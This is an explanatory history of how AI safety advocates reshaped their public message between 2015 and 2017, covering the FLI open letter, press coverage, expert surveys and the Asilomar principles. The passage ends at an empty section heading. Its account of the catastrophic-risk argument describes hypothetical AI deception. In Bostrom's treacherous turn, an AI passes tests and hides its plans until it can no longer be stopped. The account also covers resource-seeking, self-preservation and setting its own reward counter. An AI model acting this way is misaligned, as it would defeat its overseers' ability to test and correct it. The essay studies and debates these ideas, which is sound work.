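# How AI safety advocates reframed their message in response to skepticism, 2015–2017

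## What advocates warned of and what skeptics objected to

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm its makers did not intend. One strand of it began as a warning that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, could kill or disempower people on a global scale. By early 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had brought newspaper coverage to the warning, and many AI researchers disliked that coverage. Between then and 2017, advocates changed how they presented the warning. They put AI researchers forward, described the danger as accidents (unintended harm from badly designed systems), and asked the press to stop using pictures from the *Terminator* films.

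Advocates argued that work to prevent such a catastrophe should start now. Skeptics called the fear premature, vague or harmful to the field. Advocates responded with moderation, choosing milder claims, nearer-term problems or more conventional language than their argument alone would suggest. Moderation might win legitimacy, meaning that AI researchers, funders and governments accept that a concern deserves serious work. It might also bring dilution, in which the argument about catastrophe weakens or disappears from the message.

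In machine learning (ML), a system learns its behaviour from data or feedback rather than being programmed rule by rule. Designers choose an objective function, a formula that the system is trained to maximise or minimise. In reinforcement learning, a type of ML, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and learns to increase it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

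### The catastrophic-risk case in 2014

Advocates made their case mainly in two texts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute in California, circulated a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2006) before it appeared in a 2008 volume on global catastrophes. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the longer and far better known *Superintelligence* (2014). *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) still traces the intellectual roots of AI safety to this pair. Both writers were concerned with existential risk, which Bostrom defines, according to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), to include both extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

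The argument starts with a very capable system. Yudkowsky thought most people underestimate what this means because "intelligence" makes them picture a clever professor next to an ordinary person, while he had in mind the gap between humans and other animals. On a scale from amoeba to human, he wrote, the whole distance from village idiot to Einstein fits inside a small dot. Humans had no great claws or armour but came to dominate other species by inventing the means to do it. A system as far above humans as humans are above mice might come to dominate humans in the same way.

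Rapid AI progress would make this worse. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time someone writes it. Those copies could work on improving AI, and the improvements could outpace safety measures. They acknowledged that progress might also slow, since the easiest improvements come first and returns may diminish. GiveWell, a charity evaluator considering whether the field needed money, reported in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that Bostrom leaned towards a fast or medium transition but did not rule out a slow one.

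The argument needs a badly specified goal, because capability alone does no harm. Yudkowsky harshly criticized people who inferred what an AI would do from what it could do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not be wise or kind. He thought it technically easier to build one that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Yudkowsky distinguished between technical failure, where the code does not work as its programmers believe, and philosophical failure, where the code works perfectly but the programmers asked for the wrong thing.

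Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about machine learning. In the version that the forum post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces, the US Army trains a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network sorts them all correctly, but the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and it has learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. The philosopher Colin Allen, in a comment published with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* in 2012, called the story apocryphal, and it probably is. Even so, advocates were using it to explain the danger as an ML error years before anyone asked them to tone down their language.

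Advocates also warned that an AI could cause harm as a by-product of pursuing its goal. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, more energy, more matter and its own survival will usually help. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. In one example, an AI given the task of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the solar system and the people in it into computing hardware. In another, an AI that manages a paperclip factory turns them into paperclips. Bostrom called this failure "infrastructure profusion". The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists it beside "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers never meant.

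Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, put the point more formally in an online exchange that GiveWell quotes. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*, it will often push the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because the variables compete for shared resources. For example, a controller whose objective counts only factory output will empty the local reservoir if doing so raises output even slightly. The controller would be pursuing its objective as written, without malice or misunderstanding.

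The remaining step in the argument is loss of control. Bostrom used what he called the treacherous turn to explain why people might not notice the trouble and switch the machine off. While an AI is weak, it pleases its makers and passes their tests because cooperating is the best way to get what it wants. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. In his example, an AI has the goal of making a project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it is intelligent enough to realize that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it cannot yet get away with this, it hides the idea.

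The treacherous turn answers an obvious objection to the argument, but it also means that good behaviour in testing is no longer good evidence of safety. Philosophical Disquisitions describes "profound epistemic costs", while granting that Bostrom may be right and the costs unavoidable. Bostrom also anticipated the public-relations problem. In the passage that introduces the treacherous turn, he imagines decades in which smarter machines really are safer, so a long record of false alarms counts against anyone who still objects.

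All four steps have to hold, and GiveWell, which found the case plausible enough to act on, acknowledged several ways it could fail. Developers might build only tools that answer questions, not agents that pursue goals. Narrower systems might transform the world before a fully general one exists. An AI with a faulty goal might set its own reward counter to the maximum and do nothing else significant. Progress past the human level might be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from matching strong tournament players to beating everyone.

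### Who the advocates were

The advocates were few and had little money compared with the AI industry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, took in $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, had about £700,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, relied on volunteers until Musk gave it $10 million to distribute as research grants. Russell gave the cause more academic standing than any of these institutes had. The advocates also included a few younger ML researchers, among them Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory. Both advised Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), GiveWell's offshoot for larger and riskier grants, which grew into a large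 funder of AI safety work.

These people knew one another and shared some donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave heavily to MIRI and later co-founded FLI and a similar centre at Cambridge. But they had no common strategy and did not agree on what the problem was. MIRI's research was mathematics, formal logic and some philosophy. FLI's call for proposals covered liability law, autonomous weapons and the labour market. Amodei told Open Philanthropy that governments' use of advanced AI for military advantage might be among the most serious and least studied risks, and neither MIRI nor the Oxford institute had focused on that. When the advocates changed their message after 2015, they moved in roughly the same direction, but each group had its own reasons.

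### Steps toward respectability before 2015

Some of that shift had begun earlier. The Singularity Institute's 2010 statement has a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice", in which Yudkowsky and colleagues dismiss robot rebellion as science fiction and call for rational analysis, "not storytelling". They also answer the charge that concern is premature, arguing that the stakes are large and that human-level AI might arrive within decades, though nobody can be confident that it will. A reader who first saw these points in 2016 could easily have mistaken them for a response to the skeptics of 2015.

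Advocates then turned to academic publication. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both of the Singularity Institute, published a chapter on the intelligence explosion in a Springer volume. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known AI forecasts, including one from the advocates' own side, Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to acquire basic drives. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveyed the whole subject in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*, which accepted it two months before FLI's first conference.

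The institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University in late 2012, and said in January 2013 that it had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. The new name also fit a new plan. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed to hold research workshops, write up open problems as quickly as possible and leave community building to a sister organisation. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web version of the 2010 statement under the new name, refers to reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion "should such an event eventually occur", a condition that does not appear in the 2010 paper. One clause is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

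Outside criticism played a part before 2015, but it came from a sympathetic funder who wanted clearer research, well before AI's leading figures had said much on the matter. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, and he, Amodei and Steinhardt met its staff the following year to discuss strategy. Anyone who starts the comparison in January 2015 will therefore credit the skeptics with some changes that were already under way.

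### The objections

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts more than thirty objections to AI risk into six families. Yampolskiy is not neutral, and he compares some of the objectors to people who deny climate change, but his catalogue is useful. Most of what skeptics said in 2015–2017 falls under four complaints: the danger is too distant, it is too vague to work on, belief in it rests on a mistake about intelligence, and talking about it damages the field.

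Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, made the most famous version of the objection that the risks were too distant. At a technology conference in March 2015, he said that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that effort spent now is wasted when so many intermediate steps are missing, even if superintelligence is possible. GiveWell raised the same worry more carefully, writing that if the largest risks are decades away, people who can see them clearly will do the important work later, and early efforts may prove redundant or inefficient.

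Skeptics who found the warning vague complained that it gave working researchers nothing to do. Allen had objected in 2012 that Yudkowsky's rules of thumb contained no practical advice for someone designing a system. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed *Superintelligence* for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015 and criticized its central terms. He argued that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, and assumes that more of it brings more power. Neither assumption is obvious, and without them it is hard to say exactly what to guard against. Davis also thought a minimal safeguard was easier to state than Bostrom allowed. He suggested picking a number of admirable people, all dead so that the AI cannot manipulate them, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

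Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at Sheffield, made a similar complaint from a practitioner's perspective in a long 2016 blog post. He found little in the book about the concerns of people who build learning systems, such as data, uncertainty and the limits of prediction. He was more troubled by systems already in use that learn from people's personal data and influence their behaviour, and he saw plenty of work to do on those.

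Other skeptics thought the advocates were wrong about intelligence. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in November 2014 that the worry came from confusing real advances in one narrow part of AI with the enormous task of building a mind that has intentions. In a 2017 essay, he explained how the confusion arises. When a person labels a photograph "people playing frisbee in a park", we rightly assume that the person knows what a frisbee is and whether one can eat it. We assume the same of a program that produces that label, but the program has none of this knowledge. On this view, impressive results are little help in judging how near general intelligence is.

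Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, disputed a different step in the argument. He argued repeatedly in these years that people seek power and defend themselves because evolution gave them those drives, and that a machine will lack them unless someone builds them in. This contradicts instrumental convergence, the claim that self-preservation follows from almost any goal and so doesn't have to be built in. The two sides disagreed about whether the systems people actually build would reason that way, and neither had a system to test.

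The complaint about damage to the field reflected its history, since AI had twice lost much of its funding after promising too much. Yudkowsky himself remarked on its reputation for making huge promises and failing to deliver. Some researchers saw talk of doom as another form of hype, just as likely to end in disappointment or, worse, regulation. Yampolskiy reports that after he and a co-author wrote about people who might deliberately design a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them with concerns about the publication's effect on funding for AI research. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its mocking annual "Luddite Award" to those it called alarmists about an AI apocalypse.

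### Which objections a change of message could answer

These complaints differ in whether the objector could be satisfied without learning anything new about AI. If a clearer explanation, a more credible speaker, or a list of problems to solve could be enough, the objection concerns the message. Otherwise, rewording will not help.

The complaint that the warnings were vague was largely about how they were expressed. In March 2016 Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of Yudkowsky's premises he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed with part of one premise, that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of it so "jargony" that he could not tell whether he agreed. Plainer words would have helped. For researchers, the remedy was a list of problems to work on. Steinhardt had drawn one up in 2015 that included learning human values from behaviour and making a system's decisions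 transparent. Such a list meets the objection that there is nothing to do, but it does not show that solving the problems would make a superintelligence safer. GiveWell claimed only that this was "intuitively plausible".

Many objections also targeted claims the advocates had not made. Russell complained that critics kept answering arguments about spontaneous consciousness and evil intent while ignoring the one about objectives. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage likewise found that mischaracterisations of Bostrom and his endorsers were common. Better communication can clear up such misunderstandings, but a critic who understands the argument may still reject it.

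The fear for the field's reputation depended on who was speaking and in what tone, so advocates could do much to ease it by changing their message. GiveWell guessed that regulation would seem less necessary if computer scientists visibly paid more attention to the risks. If so, skeptics who feared for their funding might have a reason to support safety research.

The objection that superintelligence was far off was harder to answer. Advocates could reply that preparation might itself take decades. This argument needed no new facts about AI, but its strength depended on how long preparation would really take. They could also cite surveys of researchers' estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, though Oren Etzioni disputed what such surveys showed with one of his own in 2016. Or they could point to work that would be useful whenever superintelligence arrived, or even if it never did.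 This last reply was the most effective with working researchers, but it did not refute Ng's claim. It gave those who accepted it a reason to study current systems, but no new reason to expect a catastrophe.

Only evidence about AI could settle Brooks's and LeCun's objections, which turned on whether skill at one task carries over to others and whether systems that learn to pursue goals also come to protect themselves and gather resources. A capable system that schemed against its operators would be strong evidence for the advocates. Good behavior would prove little to anyone who accepts Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop.

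Some people rejected the warning but still supported the research. In 2008–09 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, looked into fears about losing control of AI. Yampolskiy quotes the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion as an example of the attitude he criticises. GiveWell quotes the passage that follows, which says the panelists nevertheless shared a sense that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying how complex computational systems behave. Six years later LeCun, who thought the fear of power-seeking machines was misplaced, signed FLI's open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial".

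## Replacing celebrity warnings with statements by AI researchers

In January 2015, FLI published the letter that LeCun signed. Most of the public had heard about AI risk from famous people in other fields, and FLI wanted AI researchers to speak for the cause instead. Many did over the next two years, but the celebrities kept issuing warnings, FLI kept using their names and money, and skeptics began citing AI researchers too.

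### The warnings by Musk, Hawking and Gates

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, at an MIT symposium, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and compared its makers to the man in horror stories who trusts his pentagram and holy water. In *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, Kedmey (2014) wrote that Musk had spoken with unusual force. Musk sounds more tentative in the longer quotation on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He prefaced his remark about the biggest existential threat with "If I had to guess", added "probably", and then suggested some regulatory oversight so that nobody would do anything very foolish. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* omitted these hedges, and its full headline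 called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat".

Advocates co-wrote Hawking's first warning. In May 2014 he, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The newspaper put only Hawking's name in the headline. That December a BBC reporter asked him about the new software in his speech system, and he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time".

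On 28 January 2015, after FLI's letter had come out, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, he put himself "in the camp that is concerned". He expected machines to do many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and the danger to come a few decades later. The Week's *Bill Gates* contrasted this with the view of Eric Horvitz, a research director at Gates's company, Microsoft, who had just signed FLI's letter. Days earlier, Horvitz had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented great risks.

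Musk, Hawking and Gates did not do AI research, and critics repeatedly pointed this out. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters of endlessly recycling quotations from Musk and Hawking on a subject outside both men's specialties. This does not refute their warnings, since a physicist can make a sound argument about software. But the three men had mostly offered the public short expressions of alarm with little argument, so readers who could not check the claims had to consider what the speakers knew about AI. The warnings were also less independent than they looked, because Musk had been reading Bostrom and Gates cited Musk.

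### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held its conference at a hotel in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Popular Science reported that FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months, so planning began before Musk's tweet and Hawking's BBC interview. The conference therefore cannot have started as a response to the backlash against those remarks, although Brooks and others had publicly objected by the time it opened.

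Conn (2015) counted about 80 guests in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, while Popular Science reported roughly 70. Tallinn paid for the event. Nine of the eleven people on the scientific organising committee worked in AI, including DeepMind's three founders, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Horvitz and Russell. The other two were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was on the committee.

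FLI invited no journalists and applied a stricter form of the Chatham House rules. These rules usually let participants repeat what they heard if they do not reveal who said it, but FLI let nobody share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. Researchers could therefore admit that they worried about superintelligence, or tell Bostrom that they thought the worry silly, without the press reporting it.

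The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows how gradually the organisers approached the subject of catastrophe. Saturday opened with overview talks on law, economics, the path to human-level AI and the long-term future, the last by Russell. Economists then discussed jobs and inequality. On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others considered how and when human-level AI might arrive. The organisers asked them to leave aside what would happen next, including whether such machines would have goals. Those questions were taken up at four o'clock, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke, as did Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who doubted that an explosion was likely, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Monday morning's sessions covered liability, weapons and the law.

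Conn wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by its end "essentially everyone" had signed the letter. This is the organisers' own account of guests they had picked, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The number of signatures is credible, though, since the Cambridge centre CSER counted more than 70 on the day of publication (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015).

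### What the letter asked for and what it left out

The letter came out on Sunday 11 January. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) reproduces the text. The signatories begin with the history of the field and its recent successes in speech recognition, translation and self-driving cars. They say the benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty, and recommend research to make AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that it is good for society and that people can count on the benefits. Their closest thing to a demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which few engineers would dispute.

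| | Harm named | When | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2014 | "Probably" the biggest existential threat | No date | National or international oversight |
| Hawking, December 2014 | The end of the human race | No date | No proposal |
| Gates, January 2015 | Superintelligence strong enough to be "a concern" | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | No proposal |
| FLI letter, January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | No date for harm | Research, starting now |

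The letter does not contain the words *risk*, *danger*, *threat*, *safety*, *extinction* or *superintelligence*. Its signatories do not claim that AI could escape human control, estimate when machines will match people, or ask anyone to regulate AI or slow it down. A researcher who thought Bostrom entirely wrong could sign it without contradicting himself. Selman, who helped write the letter, told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the hysteria in the press. He said that one could worry about an AI takeover, but "it's not that big of a worry for us".

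The catastrophic-risk case was in the attached research-priorities document. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is a later version of that document. It starts with near-term questions about labour markets, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, then covers four kinds of engineering work. Verification means checking that a system was built correctly, and validity means checking that it was the right system to build. Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system, and control means being able to fix it if it was built wrong. The paper's example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again.

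In the second half, Russell and colleagues repeat most of the argument from 2014 under the same four headings. They restate Bostrom's instrumental convergence in drier language and cite his book. They then discuss containers for systems that might misbehave and end with the intelligence explosion. The January attachment evidently covered these topics too. Popular Science mentions its section on superintelligence, and the French news agency AFP, in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), listed losing control of AI among the topics the signatories wanted studied.

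Russell and colleagues justify the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. They argue that the chance of building AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks need not be high, only "non-negligible". They add that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. But insurance is worth buying only if the possible loss is large, so their argument also depends on the size of the loss, which they say little about. In their own words, AI could have "a major impact on society" and failures could carry "higher costs". The statement that superintelligences could "threaten humanity" comes from a Stanford project they quote. This moderation made the argument easier to accept.

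FLI took the same care with names. Its list of prominent signatories begins with Russell, followed by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and then Horvitz. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in neural networks, are eleventh to thirteenth, and Etzioni is fifteenth. Musk is thirty-seventh and Hawking forty-sixth, just below Bostrom. AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter later that year, by which time nearly 7,000 people had signed it.

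### How the press reported it

*AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the open letter for FLI in two sober sentences about making AI robust and beneficial. The next day, CNET ran *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), whose first sentence mentioned a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". Silicon Republic used a picture of the Terminator with *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (Gorey, 2015). Gorey conceded that the group had not put things "in such dramatic terms", although the rest of his headline was about keeping AI from ending humanity. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* opened with Hawking and Musk.

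The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* shows how a mild letter became a frightening story. The signatories had made no such pledge and had recommended more research. The BBC summarised most of the letter fairly, but opened with Hawking and Musk and ended with Hawking's warning from December about the end of the human race, since the letter itself contained nothing so alarming. Moderate wording could not prevent this while two signatories had made more quotable statements elsewhere. Keeping the press out of San Juan probably did not help either, because it left reporters with a dry document and no new quotations from researchers. Popular Science instead faulted CNET and the BBC for not interviewing anyone who had worked on the letter.

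Some reporters did convey the tone FLI wanted. AFP's headline was about a "safety focus", and Popular Science called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". FLI had a mixed reaction to the other coverage. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of its founders, told Popular Science that she was alarmed by the attention to superintelligence because the group had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. Yet FLI listed the BBC and CNET stories as sample coverage on its announcement page. In December, Conn listed both outlets again among the press attention FLI felt "honored" to have received.

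### Musk's money and Hawking's name

On 15 January, four days after the letter came out, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research grants. Instead of relying on his own authority, as was usual, he cited researchers: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore giving the money. In a video released with the pledge, however, he said one could construct scenarios in which human civilisation did not recover. Popular Science had presented FLI as being in no hurry about superintelligence, and its writer added an update saying he had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on the subject. At about the same time, the Christian Science Monitor published *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

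Musk and Hawking both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Gizmodo named them as members, and TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* also named the actor Morgan Freeman. FLI chose other names for its own publicity. Its announcement of the gift, which Siegel (2015) relayed in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, identified only the AI researchers Russell and Francesca Rossi as board members.

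On 1 July 2015 FLI announced its first grants, about $7 million for 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Musk supplied about $6 million and Open Philanthropy the other $1,186,000. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. Other grants funded work on learning human preferences from behaviour, explaining AI decisions and keeping human control over weapons, as well as a MIRI project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

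The press release *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) combined both approaches. Its subtitle included "Elon-Musk-backed", and its first paragraphs cited "Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking" as evidence of growing concern. Further down, it quoted Tegmark as saying that the trouble with the *Terminator* scenario was "that it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The Oxford Martin School, which housed Bostrom's institute, still ran a news story about the grants on its website under the headline *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Fortune (2015) took up Tegmark's point, telling readers that the disasters in question were more practical than robots turning on their masters.

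Advocates had practical reasons for keeping the celebrities. Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and Musk's money made most of it possible. The programme also helped make researchers better known by giving them something to discuss in public. Kumar's release quotes three grant winners who had led or were leading the field's main societies: Rossi, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI. Rossi and Dietterich had signed the letter before any grant money was available. Veloso and Dietterich later discussed the programme on American public radio. In June, FLI had already held a dinner for the media, with Russell, two other AI researchers and Tallinn as speakers.

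Hawking moved towards the language of researchers such as Russell. In October 2015, answering questions on Reddit, he wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", and that a superintelligence with goals unlike ours would be very good at achieving them. Conn identified Hawking as an FLI adviser when reporting on the session.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Once advocates had made the opinion of AI researchers part of their case, skeptics could ask what that opinion was. Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, did so in a September 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He thought Bostrom had relied on weak surveys. In March 2016, on Etzioni's behalf, AAAI had asked its 193 fellows, senior researchers elected for their contributions, when we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom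 defined it. Eighty of them answered.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence lay beyond the foreseeable horizon. Although the survey was anonymous, 44 fellows gave their names, including Brooks, Hinton and Norvig. Hinton, Norvig and Etzioni himself had signed FLI's letter, which helped to show that AI researchers cared about safety. Their names were now helping to show that AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, though researchers could hold both views.

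Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine in November under the title "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. He had inferred their views on the threat by assuming that nobody worries about anything more than 25 years away. Russell was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning wrongly counted him as unworried. They added that, by the same logic, people would not need to think about climate change, and that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

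They also defended the survey that Bostrom had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, which did ask about consequences. Only 29 people on a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers replied, and more than half of them gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or very badly for humanity. "Badly" covers much more than extinction. Müller and Bostrom's question was more relevant than Etzioni's, although his survey had a larger sample and a better response rate.

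The surveys' results on timing are largely consistent. The median answer in Müller and Bostrom's group of most cited researchers was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Someone who held those views in 2016 would have chosen "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form. His results are evidence against the claim that senior researchers expected superintelligence soon, and a quarter of his respondents thought it would never happen. His survey did not measure how many of the other three-quarters thought it dangerous. In the same year, the research group AI Impacts was asking more researchers about outcomes as well as dates.

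### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 FLI held its next conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. More than a hundred people came. Before the meeting FLI collected proposals from earlier reports on AI and society and asked the guests to comment on a draft list of principles. The guests argued over the wording in small groups and then voted. FLI kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of the guests accepted.

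Most of the principles concern research funding, transparency, privacy, human control and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five, under the heading "Longer-term issues", bring back language missing from the 2015 letter. One calls for planning and mitigation against the risks of AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". Another requires strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves, and the final one would allow superintelligence to be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. LeCun, Bengio and Hassabis signed, along with Hawking and Musk.

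The Asilomar principles restored more of the advocates' vocabulary than of their argument. Under the principle on catastrophic risk, efforts should be "commensurate with their expected impact". A signatory who puts the expected impact close to zero can accept this and commit to almost nothing, while one who agrees with Bostrom can read it as a call for enormous effort. The principle on capabilities is a recommendation, given the lack of consensus, to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Still, this was a real change from two years earlier, when FLI had put superintelligence in an attachment. Now people who ran large AI laboratories were signing a public text that contained the word. The 90% vote doesn't show how AI researchers in general would have voted, since FLI had again chosen the guests.

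### Whether the celebrities receded

Musk took part in a discussion of superintelligence at Asilomar. Six months later, on 15 July 2017, he told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and that they should regulate it before it was too late. He thought people would not react until they saw robots going down the street killing people.

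AI researchers objected within days. Subbarao Kambhampati, who had followed Dietterich as president of AAAI, welcomed a discussion of AI's effects on society but said that Musk's megaphone was distorting it with far-fetched takeover scenarios. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, tweeted a sigh. Brooks told the technology site TechCrunch that the people who called AI an existential threat did not work in AI, a complaint critics had also made in 2014. Russell, Dafoe and the AI researchers at MIRI and Oxford were by then obvious counterexamples, but Musk drew so much more attention that Brooks could overlook them. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook then called talk of doomsday irresponsible, Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited, and the press covered the quarrel between the two billionaires.

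Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, had a similar experience the next month. He organised a letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies signed it. In its headline, the *Guardian* described Musk as leading them.

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen worked with the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford to examine 760 articles about AI that six mainstream British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Almost 12% of the articles, or about 90, mentioned Musk, who was not an AI researcher and whose companies mostly made products other than AI.

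Some of those articles may have mentioned Musk because of Tesla's self-driving software, and Brennen and colleagues did not count articles from 2014, so his share could have been higher earlier. Hawking's death in March 2018 would also have brought his warnings back into the news, whatever advocates did. Still, Musk would probably not have appeared in nearly one article in eight if advocates had succeeded in replacing him as a public voice on AI. Academic researchers were also not the main group to gain any attention the celebrities had lost. A third of the people and organisations that journalists cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products and announcements.

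## How "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned catastrophic risk into engineering accidents

The researchers who signed FLI's letter agreed that AI systems should do what people want, but the letter did not describe how they might fail to. Seventeen months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a system might fail and suggested experiments on each. Its running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, blind itself so that it sees no dirt, or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Four of the five problems restate, some closely and some loosely, an argument that Yudkowsky or Bostrom had made about far more powerful systems.

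### Accidents in place of extreme scenarios

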